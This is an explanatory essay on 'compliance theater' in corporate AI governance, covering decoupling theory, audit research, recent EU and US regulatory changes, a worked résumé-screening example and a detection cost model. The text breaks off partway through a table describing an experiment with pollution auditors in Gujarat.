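# When AI safety controls become compliance theater inside companies

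## What compliance theater means and what companies must document

Compliance theater means running controls that satisfy a requirement or an audience but do little to change the risk they are supposed to address. The audience can be a regulator, a customer's purchasing department, a board of directors or the company's own lawyers. In companies that use AI, the relevant controls include lists of AI systems, risk grades, impact assessments, sign-offs and audits. Laws, contracts and voluntary standards call for them, and almost all of them produce paperwork. The paperwork alone cannot show whether the AI systems have become safer.

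The phrase "compliance theater" comes from "security theater", which the security specialist Bruce Schneier coined in his 2003 book *Beyond Fear* for measures that make people feel safer while doing little or nothing to protect them. The older term became associated with airports in particular, and in 2007 the head of the US Transportation Security Administration used it to describe a ban on cigarette lighters that his agency was about to lift. A costlier example is the agency's $900 million program for spotting terrorists by their behavior. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2010 that the program had detected no terrorists, and that at least 16 people later involved in terrorism cases had traveled through airports where it was running. The program was real, but nobody had established that watching passengers this way finds terrorists,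 and in 2013 the same auditors found no evidence that it could.

Schneier's term, security theater, describes measures that make people feel safer, such as a bag search that reassures the travelers who watch it. Compliance theater more often involves documents. A completed risk assessment reassures someone who will probably never see the AI system and may only need to know that the assessment exists. A respectable defense of security theater is that travelers who feel safe keep flying, which is safer than driving. That defense does not apply well to company records, because a customer who trusts a certificate may hand over data or drop a check of its own.

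### Controls, artifacts and two kinds of effectiveness

A control is a measure meant to prevent, detect or correct a harm, such as a test before launch, an approval step or a monitor that raises an alarm. An artifact is the record a control leaves behind, such as a form, a register entry, a report or a certificate. A company can have a signed approval for a system that nobody examined, and an engineer can spend a week trying to break a system without writing anything down. Outsiders mostly see artifacts because documents are easier to share than the work they describe.

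Auditors judge separately whether a control would work if people followed it (design effectiveness) and whether people did follow it over some period (operating effectiveness). American accountants use this distinction in SOC 2 reports, which software vendors commonly show to customers who ask about security. A Type 1 report gives an opinion on the design of the vendor's controls at one date, and a Type 2 report adds an opinion on whether they operated over several months. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), written for banks that rely on statistical models, similarly has internal auditors judge whether the bank's practices are rigorous and effective and whether the bank has implemented its own policies.

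Suppose a company requires a recruiter to review every rejection that its screening software proposes. If recruiters skip the review in busy weeks, the control fails in operation. Organization scholars call this policy-practice decoupling, in which an organization adopts a rule but does not carry it out. Now suppose recruiters review every rejection but spend four seconds on each and see only the software's score. They are following the rule, but their reviews protect no one. Scholars call this means-ends decoupling, in which people carry out a rule faithfully but it does not produce the intended result. An auditor who samples the review log will find the skipped weeks, but the four-second reviews will look complete unless the log records how long each one took.

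Practitioners seem to worry most about compliance theater in human review. In the opinion piece *The AI governance conversation is happening in the wrong room*, Butler, a company's deputy chief of information security, complains that "human in the loop" has become "a design claim more than a control". In Butler's view, oversight is meaningful only when it has a structure and can catch the problems it is meant to catch.

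### Fraud, honest failure and useful paperwork

Compliance theater differs from fraud in that every line of the file can be true, and the people who fill in the forms may well believe in them. A manager who backdates a signature or invents a test result, by contrast, has made a false record, which the law can address.

Compliance theater also differs from honest failure. A company might test its screening software properly, on good data, and still miss a bias that shows up only among applicants from a country absent from the data. That test was not theater, because someone examined the system and the company was ready to cancel the purchase if the result was bad. Some harm will always get past honest testing, so the word "theater" stops being useful if it covers every failure.

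Compliance theater is harder to distinguish from useful paperwork, because much good safety work is clerical. When a vendor announces a flaw, a list of who uses the vendor's product saves days. According to the Federal Reserve's guidance, documentation also keeps operations going and lets a bank track recommendations, responses and exceptions. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, make a related point about model cards, the short data sheets that developers publish with their models. A card that reports a 3 percent rate of fabricated answers will still report 3 percent after the rate in daily use has climbed to 9. They consider this a difference in purpose rather than a defect, because the cards are meant to communicate information, not to block a deployment. Problems start when a company treats a card as though it could block one.

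### A résumé-screening tool and its file

A hypothetical example shows how the records accumulate. A freight company with 3,000 employees buys software that reads résumés and ranks applicants. Under the EU's AI Act, the software company is the *provider* and the freight company is the *deployer*. The freight company puts the tool through its entire governance program.

**Intake form.** The recruiting manager names the vendor, lists the data that the tool will read, and describes its purpose as "assists recruiters". The form shows that someone asked for the tool and how they described it, but not whether the description is accurate. If 400 people apply and recruiters only open the top 20, the tool is rejecting the other 380. The form also covers only the tools that people submit. A recruiter who pastes résumés into a chatbot at home doesn't file a form. This is the most common kind of *shadow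 AI*, tools or agents that people use at work without the organization's approval or knowledge. Butler believes that shadow AI creates far more exposure than most governance programs allow for, and would record each tool when people adopt it instead of in a yearly review.

**Inventory entry.** The company then adds the tool to its AI inventory, which lists each AI system it uses with its owner, purpose, status and risk level. (A published inventory is usually called a register.) The entry is evidence that the company knows it has the tool, but not that the inventory is complete or that the entry is still accurate after the vendor replaces the ranking model.

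**Risk classification.** Someone now decides whether the system is high-risk (the EU's term) or high-impact (the US government's), which determines the duties that follow. Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists hiring among its sensitive uses, so a résumé ranker starts out as high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they do work that is only "preparatory" to a human assessment. The recital explaining the exemption, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives examples such as software that indexes files or translates documents. A vendor might argue that ranking résumés merely prepares for the recruiter's judgment. That argument is weak, because any listed system that profiles individuals remains high-risk under the Act, but someone still has to reject it. The file records the category and the name of the person who chose it. That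 person often works for the team that wants the tool, and if they wrongly classify it as lower-risk, most of the later steps no longer apply.

**Impact assessment.** Human resources and the legal department answer a questionnaire. Could the system disadvantage protected groups? "Possible. Mitigation: human review; vendor has tested for bias." A reader can see that people considered the question. There is no sign that anyone measured anything, although running last year's applicants through the tool and comparing how men and women fared would be a modest job for an analyst. (New York City's hiring law requires employers to publish a calculation of this general kind, a *bias audit*, showing how often a tool favors each sex and race group.)

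A committee of five approves the system on condition that recruiters receive training. The minutes record who took responsibility and when, but they don't show that the committee could have refused. If the purchasing department signed a three-year contract in March and the committee met in May, it probably couldn't have. An *assurance review*, by contrast, is a check by people who did not build the system and who have the power to delay or change its deployment.

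**Monitoring.** Each month a dashboard reports 99.9 percent availability, 2,140 résumés processed and no complaints. These figures show that the software is running, but not whether its rankings are good or have worsened since spring. Rejected applicants who never learn that software ranked them are unlikely to complain about it. Paul and Nandy describe a hypothetical failure that such monitoring would miss. A chatbot that advises on creditworthiness passes its assessment at launch. Three weeks later the team rebuilds the document collection the chatbot draws on, and the rate of fabricated answers rises from 4 to 9 percent. Nobody reassesses the chatbot. The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment only after a "substantial modification", and the model itself has not changed.

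For the year-end audit, an outside auditor picks 25 entries from the inventory and checks that each has a form, a classification, an assessment and a signature. The company may then get an *attestation*, which is the auditor's signed opinion on its controls, or a *certification* that it conforms to a standard. Either is decent evidence that the company follows its own procedure. But if the auditor never ran a résumé through the ranker, the ranker has passed every step of the program without anyone outside the vendor examining it.

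### A working test

Two questions identify compliance theater in most cases: could the control's result have changed a decision, and did anyone check the system as well as the record?

On the question about decisions, a control passes if it could have changed one, even if it never did. A launch test that the system passed is still a real control if a failing score would have stopped the launch. Good evidence for this is a threshold that someone wrote down before the test, along with the name of a person with the authority to halt the project. The freight company's May committee fails because the contract was already signed. The same committee with the same form would pass if the contract had let the company withdraw after a bad review.

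Now suppose an analyst checks the system by taking 200 old applications, changing the first names from male to female, and running both versions through the ranker. The rankings shift, and the legal department holds the launch until the vendor explains why. This takes a few days and produces perhaps a two-page memo, much shorter than the questionnaire, but the answer to both questions is yes.

The Federal Reserve's guidance describes a similar concept, "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by people with enough expertise to criticize a model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organization to get something changed. An organization chart can easily leave out the last of these. The Federal Reserve adds that the quality of a validation depends on the rigor of the review, not the reviewers' place in the organization.

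The test has limits. Inventories and logs don't determine decisions on their own, so it makes sense to judge them by the controls they feed. An inventory that nobody consults is theater, but it stops being theater when a team uses it to choose which systems to test. A check of the system can also be shallow, with easy inputs and a low pass mark. Answering yes to both questions doesn't show how much risk a control removes. Measuring that requires outcome data, which are scarce.

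### What the EU's AI Act asks for, and when

A rule can require a company to document something, test something, or achieve a result. A company can meet a documentation requirement with paperwork alone, so rules that rely mostly on documentation leave more room for compliance theater.

The AI Act, which EU legislators adopted in 2024, has all three kinds, but as of December 2026 its main duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up the authorities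 in charge. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. Guidance from earlier in the year often still gives the August date.

The delay may last well beyond December 2027 for the freight company's tool. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market before the new date is exempt from the Act's high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. If one unit was lawfully sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A vendor who sells a résumé ranker in 2027 and never significantly redesigns it could keep selling it to private employers indefinitely without meeting the high-risk rules.

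The wording of the duties for risk management and for deployers comes from *Article 9* and *Article 26*, respectively, which are pages of the European Commission's official online edition of the Act.

| Provision | What the company must write down or announce | What it must test or achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9, risk management (provider) | A documented risk management system, with regular updates over the AI system's whole life | Tests before sale, against metrics and thresholds set in advance; a remaining risk "judged to be acceptable" |
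| Article 11 and Annex IV, technical documentation (provider) | A file that demonstrates compliance, with dated and signed test reports | Nothing of its own, though the test reports presuppose tests |
| Article 17, quality management (provider) | Written policies, procedures and instructions | Enough rigor to make the AI system compliant, whatever the company's size |
| Article 26, use (deployer) | Logs for at least six months; notice to workers and to the people whom the decisions concern | Overseers with competence, training and authority; monitoring; suspension of use if there is reason to see a risk |
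| Article 27, fundamental rights impact assessment (some deployers) | An account of who could suffer harm and what the deployer would do about it | Nothing: no test, and no level of risk that rules the system out |
| Article 49, registration (provider; public deployers) | An entry in the EU database | Nothing |

Article 9 is the strongest of these because it requires a threshold to be set before testing, which is what the working test checks for. But it doesn't specify the threshold or who judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For a résumé ranker, that will in practice be the provider, since biometric systems are the only Annex III use that can require an outside assessor. Authorities can still investigate afterwards. Paul and Nandy find the same gap in Article 15, which requires "appropriate levels" of robustness but leaves someone to choose the number that separates a pass from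 a fail. They want that number declared and justified openly, because a constant hidden in a script is no easier to audit than a PDF.

Article 26 puts real demands on the freight company, and the amendments did not change it. But the advice companies get on preparing for it tends to focus on evidence. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a practitioner's column from the privacy professionals' association, tells smaller firms they will be judged on whether they can show how each system is used, monitored and logged, and how problems are escalated. That is sound advice for an inspection, but a firm could follow all of it and still assign oversight to someone with no time to do it.

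An ordinary private employer that uses hiring software does not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. *Article 27*, as published at artificialintelligenceact.eu, limits the duty to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers in a few listed uses such as credit scoring. Organizations that must carry one out may now fill parts of it with cross-references to the data protection assessment that EU privacy law already requires. Digital rights campaigners fought to keep the fundamental rights assessment and won, but EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) warns that the cross-references could become a shortcut that narrows the assessment to data protection. It is too early to check this warning against practice.

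A small change to registration matters more. A provider who decides that a listed system is not high-risk must still register it. The original scheme, preserved in Statewatch's *Annex II*, required the entry to include a short summary of the grounds for that decision. The current list, in the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, no longer requires that summary or the list of countries where the system is on sale. The provider must still name the exemption it relies on and keep its full assessment on file for authorities who ask. Journalists, researchers and rejected applicants can therefore see that a vendor classed its product as not high-risk and which exemption it claimed, but not its reasons. They won't find the freight company in the database either, because the only deployers who have to register are public authorities and those acting for them, as the European Commission's *Frequently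 Asked Questions* on the database confirm.

The postponement covers Articles 6 to 27, which make up the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Article 49, which requires registration, comes later in the chapter and seems to have kept its August 2026 date, though it will have little effect until the rules that classify systems apply. Classification itself remains unsettled. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which went out for consultation in May, are explicitly not binding and leave the final interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

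The AI literacy duty, which already applies, has changed from requiring a result to requiring an activity. From February 2025, the Act required companies to make sure their staff understood AI well enough for their work. The European Parliament and Council rewrote that article in July. Companies must now "take measures to support" AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The legislators wanted to reduce the burden on small firms, which is a fair reason, but the change allows a company to meet the duty with an attendance list.

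### Colorado and the banks

American law has also changed, and many summaries of it are out of date. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, the first comprehensive state AI law, never took effect. It would have required companies that deploy high-risk systems to run risk management programs and conduct impact assessments. Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) cautions that a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay it. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers.

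It is hard to say whether the new law invites more theater or less. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes a shift away from governance programs and impact assessments and toward disclosures, explanations after a bad outcome, a right to correct data, and "meaningful human review". This removes much of the internal paperwork and gives people a way to challenge individual decisions that affect them. But DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the legislature also dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which was the old law's requirement for a result. Much will depend on how "meaningful" is interpreted, because someone who reviews a decision in four seconds is still a human reviewer.

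Bank supervisors have the longest experience with this kind of oversight. Their main text from 2011 was a letter known as SR 11-7, which AI governance guides still cite. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies withdrew it and issued SR 26-2, aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance leans toward checking systems, with an inventory and adequate documentation supporting that work. Banks should normally validate a model before first use, compare its outputs with what actually happened (*outcomes analysis*), and keep monitoring it. They should do the same for models they buy from vendors.

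The guidance comes closer to the working test than any other American text, but banks don't have to follow it. Failure to do so "will not result in supervisory criticism", although supervisors can still act against violations of law and against unsafe practices that stem from poorly managed models. The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own, because the agencies consider them too new and too quick to change. Banks are now adopting these systems, so a bank's chatbot falls under whatever controls the bank thinks appropriate.

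### Two voluntary frameworks

Companies outside banking mostly organize their programs around two documents that no general law requires them to adopt. The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has four functions, called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Its item GOVERN 1.6 calls for mechanisms to inventory AI systems, with resources that match the organization's risk priorities. A company satisfies this item once it has a mechanism, and it decides for itself how many of the systems in use the mechanism must find. The Measure function calls for testing, including tests for bias under conditions like those of actual use, but sets no pass mark.

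ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard also from 2023, differs in that an outside body can certify a company against it. It describes an AI management system made up of policies, assigned roles, risk and impact assessments, internal audits, regular reviews by senior management, and records of all of these. Paul and Nandy observe that both documents set out what an organization should do and deliberately leave the technical side open. This is reasonable, since one standard has to serve both hospitals and freight companies. The certificate on the freight company's website is therefore about how the company manages AI in general, and a job applicant can infer very little from it about the software that ranked her.

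## Theory: why organizations adopt controls they do not use

The freight company spends money on forms, committee meetings and an auditor for its AI governance program. Why does it keep paying if none of this shows whether the résumé ranker works? Sociologists and accounting scholars have studied versions of that question since the 1970s, mostly in schools, hospitals, charities and large corporations, and few of their answers require anyone to act in bad faith.

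### Structure as a source of legitimacy

Departments and procedures are usually explained as ways to coordinate work efficiently. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, proposed a second explanation. People come to believe that any sensible organization has certain structures, and laws, professions and courts reinforce that belief. An organization without those structures looks negligent, so it adopts them. In return it gets trust, funding and some protection from scrutiny, whether or not the structures improve its work.

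Two of their examples apply easily to AI. A company needs No Smoking signs "regardless of their enforcement" to avoid charges of negligence. Economic forecasts help win over investors "though no one may read, understand, or believe them", and if the plan fails, managers can point to the forecasts as proof that they decided prudently. An AI impact assessment can likewise help win support for a launch and later be used to defend the company against a negligence claim.

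Formal structures become disconnected from the work because general rules fit particular jobs badly. Close checks would expose the mismatch, so managers avoid them. They leave the work to professionals, state goals vaguely and stop collecting figures on results. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals treat patients and try to ignore cure rates. Outsiders such as accreditors and boards of trustees cooperate by accepting credentials at face value, because that is more stable than inspecting.

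If this theory is right, companies in one industry should have similar organization charts but very different daily practice, and they should adopt new structures even without evidence that they work. The gap between structure and practice should be widest where outsiders have trouble judging the product. Meyer and Rowan contrast cars, which customers and governments can inspect one by one, with high school graduates. A résumé ranker is hard to judge in the way a graduate is, because a company rarely learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed.

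Meyer and Rowan offered arguments and illustrations, not data, and took no position on whether such organizations serve society well. Later researchers found the pattern. Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Explaining institutional decoupling*, followed large US corporations that announced programs to buy back their own shares when investors wanted proof that someone was controlling the managers. Some bought the shares, while others left the program mostly symbolic. Anyone can check a buyback program by comparing the purchases with the announcement, but an AI review board produces no comparable number.

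### Audits that check the records

Audits have multiplied and now cover quality, security, diversity and sustainability as well as money, although Meyer and Rowan expected organizations to keep inspection to a minimum. Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, explained in his 1997 book *The Audit Society* how auditing can expand while auditors examine little of the work itself.

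An auditor with three days at a hospital can check whether it has a system for controlling quality and whether its records are complete, but she can't judge the surgery. The hospital learns what she will look for and prepares by writing procedures, choosing measures that leave a record and appointing people to deal with her. After some years, she mostly examines things the hospital created for the audit. *In checking, we trust*, in Times Higher Education, quotes Power's line that effectiveness is "not so much verified as constructed around the audit process itself". Power regards a new internal unit for handling outside auditors as an early sign of decoupling.

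This explanation fits AI less well in one respect. Auditors check a hospital's records partly because they have no quick way to check surgery, but an auditor with access to a résumé ranker could run test applications through it in an afternoon. If AI auditors still examine only the files, the reason is more likely to be cost, the vendor's refusal to give access, or the lack of an agreed pass mark.

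Power (2000), in *The audit society - second thoughts*, conceded that many of the argument's claims needed more evidence, particularly from outside the United Kingdom. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, discusses two further criticisms. One is "sampling on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases where the effect has already occurred, so they can't show how common it is. The other is that the book never explained why auditing keeps growing when almost everyone complains about it.

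Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, explains the growth of auditing with a model of the audit trail. Each time employees produce a traceable record of their performance, they get more used to treating the record as the performance, even if they know that the record distorts it. They then set up trails for new subjects. British universities, which already reported on their teaching and research, now also report on the social and economic impact of the research. The model is theoretical, but it implies that AI paperwork in companies will spread beyond what any rule or customer requires, which researchers could test.

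### Courts and regulators that accept the structures

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that organizations also shape the law that puts pressure on them. Her account, set out in full in *Working Law* (2016), starts with the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employment discrimination but is vague about what employers must do to comply. Employers responded with visible structures such as written policies, equal opportunity offices and internal grievance procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these structures as protection against lawsuits, and their use spread.

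Once most large employers had controls such as grievance procedures, judges began to see them as a sign that an employer was fair. A judge might take the existence of a grievance procedure as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether any employee had ever won a complaint through it. That gave other employers a stronger reason to set one up. Edelman called this process legal endogeneity, because the organizations that the law regulates help decide what the law means.

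Edelman and colleagues tested the idea in *When Organizations Rule* (2011) on 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly deferred to such structures over the period. The US Supreme Court made part of this explicit in two 1998 cases, which let an employer defend itself against some harassment claims by showing that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its procedures. Deference isn't a mistake if the procedure works, but Edelman's complaint was that judges often didn't check whether it did.

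AI laws use words that somebody will have to interpret, such as "appropriate" and "meaningful". Colorado's 2024 act, since repealed, went further and would have presumed that a company used reasonable care if it carried out the act's largely procedural duties. If Edelman's theory is right, "meaningful human review" in the state's new law will gradually come to mean whatever review most companies already perform. The first enforcement decisions will give some indication, depending on whether they address how reviewers work or only whether a company has them.

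### Rules that people follow without result

*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) argues from a review of earlier research that many organizations already face pressure to do what their policies say, as a tougher regulator could require. This pressure reduces policy-practice decoupling, the gap between an organization's policies and what it does. But where nobody can tell which practices produce the desired result, organizations end up carrying out, and evaluating, practices whose value is unknown. Bromley and Powell call this means-ends decoupling and consider it more common today, and more consequential, than policy-practice decoupling. They expect it to make organizations more complicated, keep them in perpetual reform and draw resources away from their main goals.

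Stricter enforcement of a procedure can therefore turn one kind of theater into the other unless someone also measures outcomes. Recruiters who had been skipping reviews could start doing four-second ones, which would take more time without protecting applicants any better.

In AI, the link between a control and the harm it should prevent is often unclear. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, recall an American model that picked out high-risk patients for extra care. Its developers were explicitly concerned about bias. But they used the cost of care as a stand-in for how ill patients were, and Black patients in the United States spend far less on care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. A bias review that never questioned the use of spending could have followed every step and still missed the problem. Kroll and colleagues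 describe audits and documentation that focus on the model alone as "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals". "Unvalidated" seems right to me only in the literal sense that nobody has shown these practices reduce harm, which is different from showing that they don't.

For *Decoupling revisited*, Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) interviewed the leaders of 200 randomly chosen charities in the San Francisco Bay Area, and 93 said they had a strategic plan or were writing their first. The plans differed remarkably. Some charities had one because a funder required it, others because the director had learned about planning on a course. Some leaders believed fervently in their plans, while others never put them into practice. A questionnaire that asked only whether a charity had a plan would have missed these differences, and a survey that counts companies with an AI policy may miss similar ones.

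Bromley and colleagues judge a practice by whether it serves the organization's core goals, so a charity's recycling program could count as decoupled even if it reduced waste. For compliance theater, the relevant goal is what the rule is meant to achieve.

### Safety work and the safety of work

In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, a paper on workplace safety, Rae and Provan (2019) distinguish "safety work", meaning activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, from "the safety of work", meaning the prevention of injury. Prevention is extremely hard to demonstrate. A warehouse with no accidents last year may have been careful or lucky, but it can easily prove that it held 50 safety meetings. Organizations therefore use evidence of safety work in place of evidence of safety. Rae and Provan conclude that safety work is primarily a performance, though it may also prevent injuries.

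They divide it into four kinds, which a critical blog post, *Smoke screen safety*, lists:

- social work affirms that people value safety
- demonstrated work proves safety to outsiders
- administrative work sets rules and follows them
- physical work changes the workplace itself

The blogger objects that the list omits helping people tackle risk, which he or she sees as the purpose of safety. The complaint about the categories is reasonable, but it doesn't affect the point about evidence. In AI governance, the counterpart of physical work would be a change to the system or its use, such as removing a feature or giving each reviewer fewer cases.

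*An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) examined how safety professionals spend their time. The professionals concentrated on administrative, demonstrated and social work, and found it hard to bring about physical changes. Line managers' objectives took priority over their advice, and the professionals often could not say what a task was meant to achieve. If AI governance staff are in the same position, hiring more of them should produce many more assessments and presentations but only a few more changes to AI systems. A company could check this by comparing its governance team's calendar with the change logs of the systems it oversees.

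### A simple cost model

A company can also arrive at a paper control by ordinary arithmetic. Suppose it must choose between a real control and one that exists mainly in documents. The paper control costs less to run, but a regulator may discover it and impose a penalty, and the company will suffer some losses that the real control would have prevented. The paper control is cheaper when

*paper cost + (detection probability × penalty) + extra expected losses < cost of the real control*

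Take some invented annual figures: $200,000 for the real control, $20,000 for the paper one, a $500,000 penalty and $50,000 in extra expected losses.

| Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Total cost of paper control | Cost of real control | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $25,000 | $95,000 | $200,000 | Paper |
| 26% | $130,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | Equal |
| 40% | $200,000 | $270,000 | $200,000 | Real |

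The real control costs $130,000 more than the paper control and the extra losses combined. Dividing that by the $500,000 penalty gives a break-even chance of detection of 26 percent. If the chance stays at 5 percent, the penalty would have to reach $2.6 million before the real control paid for itself. A low chance of detection is a practical concern for laws such as New York City's bias-audit rule, which the city has seldom enforced.

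The formula includes only the company's own losses. If the ranker wrongly rejects people who together lose $400,000 in wages, the result doesn't change unless they can sue. The kind of duty a regulator adds also matters. Requiring every company to spend an extra $40,000 on record-keeping adds the same amount to both sides of the formula, so the break-even point stays at 26 percent. Inspectors who test systems raise the chance of detection if they have reason to report what they find. A field experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, studied this incentive to report.

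The sociological theories can be expressed in the same figures. If auditors read only the records, a well-kept paper control may have almost no chance of detection. If courts halve the penalty for a company that has the right policy on file, the break-even point doubles from 26 to 52 percent. Inspection can also be unwelcome, as Meyer and Rowan point out, because it may reveal problems that are expensive to fix. If a real test has a one-in-four chance of finding a flaw that costs $200,000 to fix, it adds $50,000 to the expected cost of the real control and raises the break-even point from 26 to 36 percent. A certificate that brings in customers does not affect the comparison if both controls earn it, so researchers who study certification look at injuries or pollution to distinguish companies with real controls from those with paper ones.

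The model's weakness is its assumption that someone does the calculation. In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational corporations and found that companies under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units worked out their own responses without coordination, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes emerged without anyone planning it. A larger fine may change the mind of a manager who has calculated that a control on paper is cheaper than a working one. It will do less at a company that believes its control works, where testing the control would help more.

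### The case for documents

Documents like the freight company's file may not make a system safe, but without them it is difficult to hold anyone responsible for an unsafe one. If a rejected applicant sues, the file may be the only way to establish who approved the ranker and on what grounds. A pass mark is also harder to lower after a test if someone wrote it down beforehand. If an engineer checks a system carefully but records nothing, an investigator cannot use those checks, and the company loses the knowledge when the engineer leaves.

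Writing can also improve thinking. A manager who has to name the people a tool might harm must at least think of some, and may notice that nobody has tested the tool on them. Power, though a critic of auditing, argues that accounting can make an abstract value visible and workable. He cites the accounting scholar Anthony Hopwood, who observed that the cost of patient care was an economists' concept until accounting made it a fact that hospitals could act on. A company that counts wrongful rejections every month has done something similar for fairness. Writing probably helps only when the question is still open, since a manager who pastes in last year's answer doesn't have to think about it.

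Policies and roles adopted as symbols sometimes gain real force, a process scholars call recoupling. *The Myth Incarnate* (2010) draws on the two years Tim Hallett spent in an urban elementary school, where "accountability" had been little more than a word until a new principal began to enforce it in the classrooms. Teachers called the result "turmoil". András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) describes a post-communist government agency that adopted a formal policy, ignored it in daily work, and eventually carried it out as power shifted between groups of staff with different convictions. A "head of responsible AI" hired to reassure customers could similarly gain a testing budget and later the power to delay a launch.

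Public promises may work in the same way. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013) argue in *CSR as aspirational talk* that companies that announce ideals they don't yet meet can end up changing to meet them, because employees and critics hold them to what they said. But announcements can also let companies delay change. Case studies show that recoupling happens, but not how often, and the school's experience suggests that it is seldom comfortable. For an AI governance office, the useful evidence would be a multi-year record of whether its budget, access to systems and ability to stop projects have grown.

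Rae and Provan add a more modest defense. A company that did no safety work could not convince its stakeholders that it was doing enough, and so could not keep operating. Safety work also helps people inside the company make sense of an uncertain situation. These benefits to the organization are real, but they do little for an injured worker or a wrongly rejected applicant.

### The governance inversion hypothesis

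Decoupling theories describe structures that leave the work much as it was. Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, makes the stronger claim that more governance can reduce the control a company already had. In this account, regulation leads a company to add committees, roles and reviews. Authority over an AI system then spreads across departments, some of the new bodies have no power, outside vendors take over more of the real control, and decisions slow down. In Frimpong's example of a lending system, technology, compliance, legal, data and operations teams each govern a part, and no one has authority over the whole.

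Frimpong presents six propositions and tests none of them.

| Proposition | What a researcher could look for |
|---|---|
| Regulatory pressure adds formal structures and disperses authority over AI systems | Overlapping committees; no clear veto |
| Pressure adds symbolic structures faster than it adds control | Ethics frameworks without enforcement; advisory roles |
| Reliance on outside AI separates accountability from control | Little access to vendors' models or training data |
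| Layers of procedure slow intervention | Long escalations; delayed decisions during incidents |
| Much formal governance with little concentrated authority makes inversion more likely | Many structures, but nobody able to override the AI |
| Complex AI, dependence on vendors and weak internal authority strengthen the effect | High-risk systems; opaque models; little technical oversight |

The fifth proposition is nearly circular, because the sign of inversion it uses is almost the same as the cause it proposes. The third may be true for reasons unrelated to regulation, since many companies buy AI because they can't build it. The claims about dispersed authority and slow intervention are easier to test. A researcher could measure how long companies take to suspend a faulty system before and after a new rule applies, and the EU has postponed its high-risk duties to December 2027, which leaves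 time to collect the earlier figures. Simply comparing heavily and lightly regulated companies would be misleading, because companies with the most dangerous systems tend to face the most rules.

If any of five departments can block a launch, the company will launch more slowly and perhaps more safely, but the same structure is dangerous when all five must agree before anyone switches off a system that is already causing harm. Frimpong does not argue against regulation, and recommends that companies concentrate veto power, negotiate audit rights with their vendors, and define who has the authority to intervene.

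## Experiments on audits, inspections, checklists and security training

Theories of decoupling predict that many controls will change a company's records more than its risks. To test this for a particular control, researchers need a comparison group without it and a measure of harm that doesn't come from the control's own paperwork. Some studies of pollution, workplace injuries, surgery and computer security have both.

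### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. An outside firm visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Audit teams must renew their certification every two years, no firm may audit a plant more than three years in a row, and a firm that files false readings can lose its certification. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and the usual price was about 24,000 rupees (then around $480), well below the cost of collecting and analyzing the samples, so some auditors were evidently not taking all of them. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and only skimmed them.

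In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change auditors' incentives. They studied 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For the 2009 and 2010 audits, they randomly assigned half the plants to the new incentives and kept the old ones for the rest.

| Old terms | New terms | What changed for the auditor |
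|---|---|---|
| The plant chose its auditor | The researchers assigned one at random | Leniency no longer won business, and the plant could not replace an auditor who reported bad news |
| The plant paid whatever price it could negotiate | A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees | The fee covered the cost of real measurements and did not depend on the result |
| Hardly anyone checked the readings | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of them, unannounced | A false reading could come to light |
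| Accuracy did not affect pay | In the second year, pay ran from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well the auditor's readings matched the colleges' | Accurate reports earned more |

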